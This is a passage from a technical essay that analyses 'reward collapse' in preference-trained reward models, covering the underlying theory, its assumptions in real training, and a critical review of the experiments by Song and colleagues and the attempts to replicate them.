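$$\mathbb{E}\,U\big(|X-X'|\big),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reward distribution. If $U$ is bounded, increasing and strongly concave, exactly one distribution on the interval maximises this expectation, and the best scores converge to it.

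Their derivation of the limit for $z^\gamma$ starts from this result. It gives a condition that the best distribution satisfies, then checks that the Beta distribution satisfies it. A distribution $\mu$ satisfies the condition if $\mathbb{E}\,U(|X-c|)$, with $X$ drawn from $\mu$, has the same value for every $c$ between 0 and 1. In terms of charges, the potential is the same all along the line, so no charge could lower its energy by moving.

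To see why passing the test is enough, let $\langle\mu,\nu\rangle$ be the expected value of $U(|X-Y|)$ when $X$ comes from $\mu$ and $Y$ independently from $\nu$. For any rival distribution $\nu$,

$$\langle\nu,\nu\rangle=\langle\mu,\mu\rangle+2\langle\nu-\mu,\mu\rangle+\langle\nu-\mu,\nu-\mu\rangle.$$

The middle term is zero, because averaging a constant gives the same result under $\nu$ as under $\mu$. The last term can't be positive. For $0<\gamma<1$ there is a positive constant $C$ with

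$$|x|^\gamma=C\int_0^\infty\frac{1-\cos(xt)}{t^{1+\gamma}}\,dt,$$

and substituting this formula turns the last term into

$$-C\int_0^\infty\frac{|\hat\nu(t)-\hat\mu(t)|^2}{t^{1+\gamma}}\,dt,$$

where the hats denote Fourier transforms. So the rival can do no better than $\mu$, and it does strictly worse unless the two are identical.

The check on the Beta distribution becomes short after a change of variable. Write $x=(1-\cos\varphi)/2$ and $b=2c-1$. Up to a constant factor, the expectation is then

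$$\int_0^\pi\left(\frac{|\cos\varphi+b|}{\sin\varphi}\right)^{\gamma}d\varphi.$$

For any positive $\tau$, the angles at which the ratio in brackets is at most $\tau$ form an interval of length $2\arctan\tau$. Changing $c$ slides that interval along without stretching it. The ratio therefore takes small and large values equally often for every $c$, and the integral is always the same. (Song and colleagues adapted their proof from an answer on the website Mathematics Stack Exchange.)

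The maximisation breaks down at $-1/z$. Calef and Hardin explain that when $s\ge1$, every continuous distribution on the interval has infinite energy, so comparing energies can't identify the uniform one. For these $s$, finitely many distinct points still have finite energy, and their lowest-energy arrangement approaches the uniform distribution as the number of points grows.

### Why the log-sigmoid piles scores at both ends

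Unlike the Beta distributions, the best distribution for the log-sigmoid puts a positive share of the scores at exactly 0 and at exactly 1, with the rest spread continuously in between.

If two scores are tied strictly inside the interval, raising the higher-ranked one and lowering the other by the same small amount always increases the total. This widens the gap between them and leaves the terms involving other completions unchanged to first order. Two scores tied at 1 can't be separated this way because the higher-ranked one can't rise. Only the second can be lowered, which narrows its lead over every completion ranked below it.

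Whether separating tied rewards improves the objective depends on the function's slope at zero. For $z^\gamma$, $\log z$ and $-z^{-\gamma}$ the slope is infinite, so a small enough separation always gains more than it loses elsewhere, and the optimum has no ties. The log-sigmoid has a finite slope at zero, so ties can remain. A lower-ranked completion can gain more from its lead over the many below it than it loses by tying with the few above it.

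Song and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the lumps. Raising the score of the $k$-th completion changes the total at the rate

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_k}=\sum_{j>k}U'(r_k-r_j)-\sum_{i<k}U'(r_i-r_k).$$

All the differences lie between 0 and 1, and the slope of a concave function falls as the difference grows. Each of the $n-k$ gains is therefore at least $U'(1)$, and each of the $k-1$ losses is at most $U'(0)$. The gains are sure to win as long as

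$$(k-1)\,U'(0)<(n-k)\,U'(1),$$

so every completion ranked high enough to satisfy this condition must score 1. As $n$ grows, the share of completions at the top is at least

$$\frac{U'(1)}{U'(0)+U'(1)},$$

and the same share, at least, scores 0. For the linear utility the two slopes are equal and the formula gives one half at each end. For $\log\sigma(cz)$ it gives

$$\frac{2}{3+e^c},$$

which is about 35% at each end for $c=1$ and 3.5% for $c=4$.

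The second figure makes the lumps at $c=4$ look negligible, but it is only a bound, and a loose one. It treats each lower completion as if it were a full unit away, where the gain from widening the gap is smallest. In the author's numerical solution of the limiting problem, the share at each end is about 38% for $c=1$ and about 20% for $c=4$. The lumps also appear at realistic values of $n$. With eight completions and $c=4$, the best scores are approximately

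$$1,\;1,\;0.80,\;0.60,\;0.40,\;0.20,\;0,\;0.$$

With $c=1$ the rewards are about 1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. In both cases the optimal solution gives the first and second completions the same reward, which discards part of the labeller's ranking. A model trained on the log-sigmoid within a bounded interval could therefore become worse at telling excellent answers apart as it approaches this optimum.

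A detail of the code can also produce the lumps. The logarithm and $-1/z$ are infinite at zero, so in training Song and colleagues replaced them for positive differences with $\log(z+0.1)$ and $-1/(z+0.1)$, which have finite slopes at zero. By the formula above, the modified logarithm puts at least 8% of the scores at each end for large $n$, whereas the exact logarithm puts none there. For the modified $-1/z$, the guaranteed share at each end is under 1%.

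### High scores mirror low ones

For any strictly concave, increasing $U$, the best scores are symmetric around one half:

$$r_i+r_{n+1-i}=1.$$

The top and bottom scores add up to 1, as do the second from the top and the second from the bottom, and so on. Song and colleagues prove this by reflecting the list, which means subtracting every score from 1 and reversing the order. The reflected list has the same differences between higher- and lower-ranked completions, so it has the same total. Only one list of scores attains the maximum, so the reflected list must be the same as the original.

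Each prompt's scores therefore average exactly one half, with as many above one half as below, however many of the completions are good. Suppose a labeller ranks the answers "Wellington", "Auckland", "Christchurch" and "Sydney", in that order. Only the first is correct, so the natural scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, but $\log\sigma(4z)$ gives "Auckland" 0.70. Using $z^{0.8}$ raises "Auckland" to 0.97, almost level with the right answer, even though this function is more polarising and so seems better suited to a closed-ended prompt. If three of the four answers are correct, the same function scores the third correct answer too low, at 0.03.

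A polarised distribution therefore suits a closed-ended prompt only when about half of the ranked completions are right. The proposed remedy, letting $U$ vary with the prompt, changes how far the scores are from one half but not how many are above or below it.

The symmetry comes from summing the same function over all pairs of a strict ranking. The listwise loss doesn't have it, so its middle score for three completions was 0.66 and not 0.5. Ties can also break the symmetry. If the labeller marks the three wrong cities as equally bad and the developer drops the tied pairs, only the three comparisons with "Wellington" are left in the sum, and the best scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0 for any increasing $U$.

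## When the argument applies to real reward-model training

The argument for a shared reward distribution assumes that scores lie in a fixed interval, that every pair of responses has one fixed winner, and that training comes close to the optimum. Ordinary reward-model training often violates all three assumptions. Some violations remove the effect, while others only change the scores that prompts share.

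### Scores without a ceiling

Most reward models can output any number. In the usual design, which Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe, the network turns a prompt and completion into a list of numbers, its last hidden state, and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Song and colleagues pass this sum through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. (A sigmoid never quite reaches either end, so their model can approach the best scores but not attain them.)

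Without a bound on the scores, the log-sigmoid objective has no maximum on consistent rankings. Once a model orders every pair correctly, doubling all its scores improves every term in the sum. So there is no best set of scores for the prompts to share, and the result depends on the steps the training algorithm takes.

For linear models, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where it moves. They studied logistic regression on data that some choice of weights $w$ classifies perfectly, meaning that $w\cdot x_k>0$ for every example $x_k$. No finite weights minimise the loss, so under gradient descent they grow forever. After $t$ steps they have the form

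$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\ \text{ such that } w\cdot x_k\ge 1 \text{ for all } k,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest one that puts every example at least 1 on the correct side. It emerges because each example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as $e^{-w\cdot x_k}$. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still pull noticeably, and they pull towards wider margins.

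Rankings fit this setting. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that a linear Bradley-Terry reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two completions' features. Each comparison supplies one example with feature difference $x_k$, and $w\cdot x_k$ is the gap between the two completions' scores.

What follows from this for reward collapse is the author's own inference. Suppose the completions' feature lists all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so that training can move any score without moving the rest. The squared length of $\hat w$ is then the sum of the squared scores, and the problem splits into one problem per prompt: minimise $\sum_i r_i^2$ while keeping every completion at least 1 above the next. For any scores with average $\bar r$,

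$$\sum_i r_i^2=n\bar r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)^2,$$

so the minimum has an average of zero and neighbouring gaps of exactly 1. With four completions, the scores grow as $\log t$ times 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Stories and factual questions alike get evenly spaced scores. Rescaled to the unit interval, they would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, close to the 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0 that $\log\sigma(4z)$ gives within the interval.

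Reward collapse therefore still occurs without the ceiling in this idealised case. If all scores start out equal, it occurs from the first step, because every prompt's scores then follow the same path.

Real features are not independent, which matters more without a ceiling. Suppose three answers about New Zealand's capital are ranked with a helpful sentence naming Wellington first, the bare word "Wellington" second and "Sydney" last, and their features are $(4,1,1)$, $(3,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$. These lists are linearly independent, so a linear model could still produce the shared scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and an objective confined to the unit interval would favour them. The maximum-margin weights, however, are $(1,0,0)$, giving scores proportional to 4, 3 and 0. The gap between the right and wrong answers therefore grows three times as fast as the gap between the two right answers, whereas three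 stories with independent features get two equal gaps. If a pretrained model already represents the two right answers as similar and the wrong one as different, long training without a ceiling can preserve that difference.

Training also approaches the limit very slowly. Gaps grow as $\log t$, so reaching a gap of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as $1/t$, while the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction only at a rate of $1/\log t$. They add that Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, changes the direction that training favours.

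*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth, for losses whose tails shrink faster than any power. These losses include the log-sigmoid but not $-1/z$. Neither paper covers a transformer with all its layers being trained, so even spacing is a prediction about a simplified model.

### Penalties on large scores

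Some recent training methods hold scores down with an extra term in the loss. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, train reward models on web text, treating a passage's true continuation as preferred to continuations from other passages. To the Bradley-Terry loss they add a penalty proportional to

$$s(\text{chosen})^2+\text{average of } s(\text{rejected})^2,$$

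where $s$ is the score. They give two reasons. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's scores free to shift up or down together, and weak labels can inflate the scores until the model is overconfident.

In their comparison, the reward model gained up to 7.7 points on a benchmark of reward-model accuracy with the penalty and up to 6.4 without it. The difference was larger when they used the reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers, where the gain was 5.4 points with the penalty and 2.8 without it. But on mathematics, the subject of the training text, the peak gain was slightly higher without the penalty, at 16.9 points against 16.4.

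A squared-score penalty, which developers add for stability, gives the objective a finite optimum again and so restores one of the conditions for reward collapse. The penalty depends only on the scores and makes the best set of scores unique, so a sufficiently flexible model would give the same scores to any two prompts with the same pattern of comparisons. For example, with a penalty weight of 0.01 and one pair per prompt, the preferred completion would score 1.68 and the rejected one −1.68 on every prompt (the author's calculation).

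Weight decay penalises the squared weights instead of the squared scores, and it affects scores less uniformly. The two penalties are the same when features are independent and of equal length, but when features are correlated, completions that the network represents as similar can keep similar scores. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and others that vanishingly small weight decay leads to the maximum-margin direction.

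Hong and colleagues use a third method, a penalty that pushes the sum of rewards in a training batch towards zero. They attribute reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to hidden states that vary too much in size, and report that the penalty reduces this variation and improves accuracy by over 5% on complex comparisons. But a sum of zero does not by itself limit the gaps between rewards, since 10 and −10 sum to zero just as 1 and −1 do.

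### Labels that disagree

So far every pair has had a fixed winner. Suppose instead that many labellers judge the same pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first completion. The pair then contributes, on average,

$$p\,U(z)+(1-p)\,U(-z),$$

where $z$ is the first score minus the second. Widening the gap now raises the first term but lowers the second. For $U(z)=\log\sigma(4z)$ the two effects balance when $\sigma(4z)=p$, which gives

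$$z=\frac14\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best gap is 0.10 if 60% of labellers prefer one story to another, and 0.74 if 95% prefer "Wellington" to "Sydney". From about 98% upwards, it is the full width of the interval. Disagreement among labellers provides the information that a single ranking lacks. It also removes the need for a ceiling, because the best gap is finite whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

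The 2023 version of the paper by Song and colleagues extends their analysis to this case. They assume that completion $i$ has an underlying quality $\theta_i$ and beats completion $j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, a rule known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The objective for one prompt becomes

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,U(r_i-r_j).$$

Their Theorem 5 bounds the difference between the best scores for two completions:

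$$|\hat r_i-\hat r_j|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{U(1)\,(1+e^{\theta_{\max}})\,|\theta_i-\theta_j|}{\mu}},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ limits how far apart the qualities can be and $\mu$ is the strong-concavity constant. Completions of nearly equal quality must therefore get nearly equal rewards.

The proof replaces the two scores with their average. By strong concavity, this raises the objective by at least a constant multiple of $(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)^2$. The unequal winning probabilities can lower it by at most a constant multiple of $|\theta_i-\theta_j|$. At the optimum no change can improve the objective, so the increase can't exceed the decrease, and $|\hat r_i-\hat r_j|$ is at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{|\theta_i-\theta_j|}$.

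The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. The proof needs $U$ to be positive, so for $\log\sigma(4z)$ we first add a constant, which doesn't affect the best scores. If all the qualities lie within 1 of each other, the resulting bound exceeds 1, the width of the whole interval, unless $|\theta_i-\theta_j|$ is below about 0.005. At that difference in quality, labellers prefer the better completion only 50.1% of the time.

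A much stronger result holds for the log-sigmoid (the derivation is the author's own). Each pair's term in the objective is largest when $r_i-r_j=(\theta_i-\theta_j)/4$. The scores $r_i=\theta_i/4$, plus a constant, satisfy this for every pair, and they fit in the unit interval as long as the qualities span no more than 4. The best scores are then spaced exactly in proportion to the true qualities, so two prompts with different quality distributions get different reward distributions and reward collapse does not occur.

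That result requires the actual preference rates, which most datasets don't contain. Sun and colleagues observe that reward-modelling datasets typically compare each completion with another only once. The observed rate is then always 0 or 1, even for a pair that would divide labellers 60 to 40. A flexible model can fit the one recorded outcome as if it were certain, so label noise alone does not prevent collapse.

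Even a few labels per pair would help. Five labellers would agree unanimously on about 77% of pairs with $p=0.95$, but on only about 9% of pairs with $p=0.6$. Most clear pairs would therefore still get the widest possible reward gap, but most close pairs would not.

Without repeated labels, a model can only estimate preference rates by learning from similar comparisons on other prompts. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for this when the model is a neural network that takes fixed embeddings (lists of numbers representing the text) as input and the true reward is smooth enough. As comparisons accumulate, the network's score gaps approach the true ones across most of the embedding space. The bound contains the factor $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is about five times as large at $p=0.95$ as at $p=0.6$. Gaps are therefore hardest to estimate for pairs with an obvious winner, such as a right and a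 wrong answer to a closed-ended question.

### One pass or several

The number of passes over the data largely determines whether a model learns preference rates or memorises individual outcomes. During the first pass, the model meets each ranking before it has had a chance to fit it. On average, its updates reduce the expected loss on fresh labels, and under the Bradley-Terry model the optimum for that loss has the gaps that the preference rates imply. On later passes the model has already seen the outcomes, and it can lower the loss further by remembering which completion won. Single-pass training is therefore closer to the setting in which Zhu and colleagues recover the true reward, and repeated passes move it towards the setting of Song and colleagues. (This reading of the two regimes is again the author's inference, and a large enough update could fit a ranking on first contact.)

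Stopping after one epoch (one full pass over the data), as InstructGPT's developers did, is still common. *RLBFF* (2025) reports training its Bradley-Terry model for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". Its other reward models with numerical outputs also train for one epoch, for a fair comparison. Its generative reward models, which produce a "Yes" or "No" in text, train for three.

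*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes training for one epoch as the accepted best practice but finds that training for more than one can be beneficial. That finding is based on the paper's own benchmark, which mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one right answer out of four. This measure barely reflects the spread of scores, so a developer who adds a second or third epoch because accuracy rises could bring the model closer to reward collapse without noticing.

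Song and colleagues accept that early stopping can avoid the collapse, but they object that the stopping point is "somewhat arbitrary" and that a model stopped early might neglect other important features. Work by Soudry and colleagues gives some support to the second objection. They show that a classifier can keep improving after its training error reaches zero, even while its loss on validation data (examples held out from training) rises.

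The first objection is weaker, because the validation loss penalises overconfidence and so offers a principled stopping rule. If labellers split 60 to 40 on a held-out pair, a model whose reward gap implies a 60% preference has an expected loss of 0.67, while one whose gap implies 98% has an expected loss of 1.58. Both models pick the same winner, so their accuracy is identical. Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise therefore directly helps keep the gaps from growing too large.

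Accuracy and validation loss can reach their best values at different points in training. If accuracy is still rising after the validation loss has started to increase, the developer has to choose between a model that orders more pairs correctly and one with more accurate reward gaps. The validation loss is also an average over prompts, so the best stopping point for stories may be too early or too late for factual questions.

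Early stopping also can't create differences between prompts on its own. In the idealised case of independent features, rewards spread apart in the same way on every prompt, and stopping earlier only makes the gaps between them equally smaller everywhere. Early stopping helps real models because their features overlap across prompts. Patterns that recur in many comparisons, such as a preference for correct answers, can widen the gaps on clear prompts before the model has memorised the outcomes on prompts where the ranking is arbitrary.

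Longer training also doesn't guarantee that a network reaches the optimum. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a neural network finds the global minimum of its loss, and their error bound includes a term for the gap between the loss reached and that minimum. The bounds on collapse also depend on the remaining gap, so the number of epochs alone isn't enough to establish whether a model is in the interpolating regime.

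### Pairs instead of longer rankings

Song and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that most open preference datasets contain only a handful of responses per prompt, usually a single pair. Malik and colleagues call pairs the canonical format. The format was still in use in September 2026, when *Patterning in Practice* studied reward models trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, in which each record has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

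With two completions on a bounded interval, the best scores are always 1 and 0, so the more complex reward distributions that arise with longer rankings don't occur in these datasets. The theory predicts only that every pair ends up with the same gap.

Without a ceiling, even this prediction holds only loosely over realistic training times. For a pair whose feature difference has length $d$ and is orthogonal to those of other pairs, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives a gap of approximately

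$$\log t+\log(\eta d^2)$$

once the gap is large. In the limit the first term dominates and all gaps become equal in proportion. But a pair whose features lie twice as far apart has a gap about 1.4 wider throughout, and ten times as far apart makes it 4.6 wider. Since $\log t$ is only 6.9 after a thousand steps, such differences remain substantial. Pairs that the network represents as very different keep a visibly wider gap, though this need not match how strongly people prefer the winner. (The formula is the author's own derivation.)

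Pairs also give the model little information about any single completion. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where the public votes between two models' answers. One arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, but a dataset of separate pairs has only $N/2$ for $N$ completions. With so few comparisons, the model can learn reliable reward gaps only from features that many completions share.

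Some training sets have many rejected completions for each preferred one. In the largest batches that Fan and colleagues used, each passage had one true continuation and 31 rejected ones, which were not ranked against each other. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the ranking loss is lowest when the true continuation scores 1 and the other 31 score 0. That distribution suits a question with one right answer, but a flexible model would also assign it when several of the rejected continuations could plausibly follow the passage.

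Developers could also collect comparisons between different prompts, which would link the prompts' scores. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to completions of the same prompt, and test cross-prompt comparisons in their experiments.

### Completions outside the training set

The theorem applies only to the completions that labellers ranked. A reward model is mostly used to score new completions, which the language model writes during reinforcement learning, and the proof does not determine those scores. A perfectly collapsed model could have scored four training answers 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0, yet give ten new, correct answers almost identical rewards.

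Hong and colleagues distinguish four situations in which a reward model is used on new data, depending on whether the prompts are familiar or new and whether the responses come from the models that wrote the training completions or from different ones. Even when the prompts and response models are both familiar, the data can include newly sampled text that the theorem doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning moves further from the theorem's setting, because the language model changes as it trains and its responses come to differ from those that labellers saw.

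The shared reward distribution should also appear on new prompts if the reward model learned general features that spread every set of answers out evenly. It may not appear if the model memorised details of individual completions to fit the training rankings, because those details may have little effect on new text. The theorem doesn't imply that either case is more likely.

The "Ties" section of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues has 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the margin between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Evenly spaced scores would fail the second condition whenever a question has more than two correct answers. With all seven colours in the set, the correct answers would span six gaps, and only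 one gap would separate the lowest of them from the highest-scoring wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. One with 8 billion parameters scored 76.4 out of 100 on this section, and one with 70 billion scored 88.3. The score combines ordinary accuracy with the test of margins, so it doesn't show how many questions had suitable gaps. Still, scores this high would be unlikely if the models spaced their rewards evenly on most of the questions. They suggest that a reward model trained in the ordinary way on pairs can give equally good answers similar rewards on prompts it has never seen.

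## Experiments that show the effect, and attempts to repeat them

The direct evidence that training produces reward collapse comes from two experiments by Song and colleagues. In the first, from 2023, they defined the correct ranking of a question's answers by length. The second, in the 2025 version of the paper, used questions and answers from StackExchange, a network of websites whose users vote on one another's answers.

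### Answers ranked by word count

Public preference datasets rarely have more than two responses per prompt, and their rankings are noisy, so Song and colleagues built their own data for the first experiment. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset of questions with long answers, and cut each answer off at eight different points to make eight completions. They always ranked longer completions above shorter ones.

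Each question was randomly labeled open-ended or closed-ended. For an open-ended question, the eight lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For a closed-ended question, most lengths were close to either 30 or 60 words, to imitate answers that are either wrong or right. A sentence added to the prompt stated the question's type. If rewards followed length, open-ended questions would have a nearly uniform reward distribution and closed-ended questions would have two clusters.

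The training set had 8,192 questions and the test set had 16. Each question had eight ranked answers, which make 28 pairs, so the training set contained 229,376 comparisons. The reward model was DeBERTa V3, a Microsoft language model with fewer than half a billion parameters, and a sigmoid kept its scores between 0 and 1. Training lasted 1,000 steps of roughly eight questions each, or about one pass over the data.

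Four of the runs used one fixed utility function for every question:

- With $U(z)=z$, both types of question ended up with polarised rewards. This suits the closed-ended questions but not the open-ended ones.
- With $U(z)=-1/z$, both types ended up with nearly uniform rewards, so now the closed-ended questions had the wrong distribution.
- With $U(z)=\log z$, the two types again had very similar rewards.
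- With the log-sigmoid, the rewards for the two types gradually converged during training. The two longest answers ended up with almost the same score, and so did the two shortest, which matches the lumps at 0 and 1 that the theory predicts.

The first three functions gave the same result on the 16 test questions as on the training questions. The 2023 version of the paper plots these results as curves of reward against rank, so readers have to judge by eye how closely the two types agree.

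Real open-ended and closed-ended prompts differ in topic, wording and answer length, any of which could affect a reward model's scores. Because of the random assignment, the two types in this experiment differ only in answer length and the added sentence. The model was also able to treat the types differently, since their rewards stayed apart in a further run that used a different utility function for each type.

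Sixteen test questions, about eight of each type, are enough to detect an effect of this size. Assuming that scores at a given rank have a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the difference between the two types' average scores has a standard error of 0.05. The third-longest answer would score about 0.71 under a uniform distribution and 1 under a polarised one, a difference of almost six standard errors. But a difference of 0.05 between the types could easily go unnoticed.

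### What the model had to learn

Each answer's score depends only on the prompt and that answer. The model never sees the other seven answers, so it can't directly work out where an answer ranks. This makes the result for $-1/z$ more surprising than the result for the linear utility. (The calculations here and in the next subsection are the author's own, with lengths chosen to resemble those in the experiment.)

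Suppose an open-ended question has answers of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 words, and a closed-ended one has answers of 27, 29, 31, 33, 57, 59, 61 and 63 words. Under the linear utility, the best scores are 1 for the longer half and 0 for the shorter half. A model can produce these scores for both questions by giving 1 to answers above 45 words and 0 to the rest. This rule doesn't depend on the type of question, so collapse under the linear utility is easy to learn.

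No such rule works for $-1/z$, whose best scores are spaced almost evenly. The 27-word answer is the shortest in its set, so it should score 0. The 20-word answer to the open-ended question is the second shortest in its set, so it should score about 0.14. A model that used only length would have to score 20 words above 27, and would then misorder two answers of those lengths to the same question. To give both types of question the same almost even spacing, the model has to use the sentence that states the question's type, which was meant to let it tell the types apart, to convert length into reward differently for each.

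The objective strongly favors this. If the score measured length, as $(\text{words}-10)/70$, the closed-ended answers would score between 0.24 and 0.33 in the lower cluster and between 0.67 and 0.76 in the upper one. This is roughly the distribution that closed-ended questions are supposed to have. But the average utility per pair would be −4.05 under the version of $-1/z$ used in training, $-1/(z+0.1)$, compared with −2.37 for evenly spaced scores. Most of the difference comes from pairs within a cluster, where turning a gap of two words into a gap of 0.14 in reward raises the utility.

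The type sentence also helps to explain why the effect carried over to the test questions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The model could learn a general rule based on an answer's length and the stated type, and that rule also applied to the test questions. Human judgements of quality rarely follow such a simple rule.

### One pass was enough

Reward collapse occurs in the word-count experiment because the labels contain no disagreement. A 31-word answer always beats a 29-word one, just as an 80-word answer always beats a 10-word one, so both preferences have a probability of 100%. The collapsed scores are therefore the best scores for fresh data as well as for the training data. Memorising individual outcomes over repeated passes had seemed to be the main route to collapse, but it can't be the main cause here, because collapse appeared after about one pass.

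Early stopping based on validation loss would not protect against collapse here, because validation questions ranked by word count have the same collapsed optimum as the training questions. A model could move towards collapse while its validation loss kept improving.

Human labellers disagree, especially about answers of similar quality. The experiment could include this disagreement without changing the questions, answers or model. Suppose an answer's quality is its word count divided by 20, and the preferred answer in each pair is drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. The longer answer would then win about 62% of the time if it were 10 words longer, but only 52% of the time if it were 2 words longer. Under $\log\sigma(4z)$, the best score for an answer would be its word count divided by 80, plus a constant. The scores for open-ended questions would be evenly spaced, 0.125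 apart, and those for closed-ended questions would form two clusters about 0.375 apart. Reward collapse should then disappear, as long as the model learned the preference rates instead of memorising single outcomes.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward model trained on perfectly consistent rankings can reach the collapsed solution in practice and extend it to new prompts. It is little guide to how often this happens with human preferences, because its rankings contain none of the disagreement that does most to prevent collapse.

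### Answers from StackExchange

The experiment in the 2025 version addresses part of this problem by using natural text. Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B on 128 StackExchange prompts, each with five ranked answers, for 10 epochs. As training went on, the rewards varied less and less from prompt to prompt. They interpret this as evidence that reward collapse also occurs outside the artificial word-count setting.

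The training set has only 128 prompts with five answers each. That gives 10 pairs per prompt and 1,280 comparisons in total, less than 1/170 as many as in the word-count experiment. The model has 1.3 billion parameters and is trained on each ranking ten times. These conditions favor reaching the interpolating regime, where the theory applies, but they are far from ordinary practice. InstructGPT, for example, used a single pass over a much larger dataset.

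A fall in the variation between prompts is also weaker evidence of reward collapse than it appears. Before a model learns to rank the answers, the best-ranked answer might score high on one prompt and low on another. Afterwards, it scores high on nearly every prompt. The variation at each rank therefore falls as the model learns the order, whether or not the reward distributions become the same.

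A numerical example (again the author's own) shows how large this fall can be. Suppose every answer's score early in training is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to its rank. At each rank, the scores then have a standard deviation across prompts of 0.29. Now suppose training ends perfectly, without any collapse. Half the prompts are open-ended and have the scores 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, while the other half have two correct answers and the scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The standard deviation, averaged over the five ranks, has fallen by about two thirds, to 0.10, even though both types of prompt have the distributions they should have.

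Collapse is distinctive because the variation keeps falling towards zero and different types of prompt end up with the same scores. The StackExchange experiment didn't compare types of prompt, and its 128 prompts may all have been fairly similar, in which case similar reward distributions could be appropriate. A programming site, for example, has many questions with several workable answers of differing quality, but few that resemble a request for a story or a question about a capital city.

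The theory can be tested more sharply with rankings of five answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal scores are symmetric around 0.5 for any strictly concave utility function, so the middle answer scores exactly 0.5. With $\log\sigma(4z)$, the five scores should be about 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0. If the middle score stayed near 0.5 both on prompts with four good answers and on prompts with only one, that would be hard to explain except by reward collapse.

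The word-count experiment compares two types of question and tests new questions, but its rankings are artificial and perfectly consistent. The StackExchange experiment uses natural questions and answers, but it repeats a very small set many times and doesn't separate them by type. Neither experiment trains in the ordinary way on a large set of human rankings and then compares open-ended with closed-ended prompts.

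### The search for independent tests

A limited search found no independent test of reward collapse. The search did not include every paper that cites the finding, nor any theses or the discussion pages of the public code, so a replication may exist.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured how each stage of a controlled training process changed the diversity of a series of language models. They distinguish diversity in a model's predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) from diversity in its complete outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two kinds differently. Another version of the abstract adds that they compared their models with some open-weight ones, and gives the example of ChatGPT seeming to know only a handful of jokes. Both kinds of diversity describe a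 language model's output rather than the distribution of rewards, so the study doesn't test reward collapse, although its title suggests it might.

Diversity can also fall where no ranking loss is involved. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several versions of a language model that went through different training stages. In one version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to the paper, rewarding correct answers concentrates the model's probability on the most common correct method. This reward comes from checking answers rather than from a model trained on rankings, so reward collapse can't explain the drop in diversity.

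*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also says that O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step. That finding would be equally compatible with reward collapse and with reinforcement learning narrowing a model's output even when the reward is good. Telling the two apart would require examining the reward model's scores.

The "Ties" benchmark by Malik and colleagues is still the closest thing to evidence against widespread collapse. For models trained on pairs of answers, the theory predicts only that the reward gap becomes the same in every training pair. The benchmark tested such models on longer lists of new answers, so it didn't check this prediction.

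A direct test would require fairly few resources. A researcher could take a dataset with at least four ranked completions per prompt, have people label the prompts as open-ended or closed-ended, and record all the scores after each epoch. If the reward model's scores are unbounded, it would make sense to rescale each prompt's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The top and bottom scores would then be the same for every prompt, so only the scores in between could provide evidence.

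The same measurements on new completions would show whether any collapse extends beyond the training data. Repeating the experiment with several labels per pair would test how much human labelers must disagree for different prompts to keep different reward distributions.

### Swapping the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025), Mao, Xu and colleagues tested how much a reward model uses the prompt. They took pairs of responses that the model had trained on, replaced each pair's prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset, and measured the reward gap between the two responses again. The gap should change a great deal if the model's preference depends mostly on how well each response answers its prompt.

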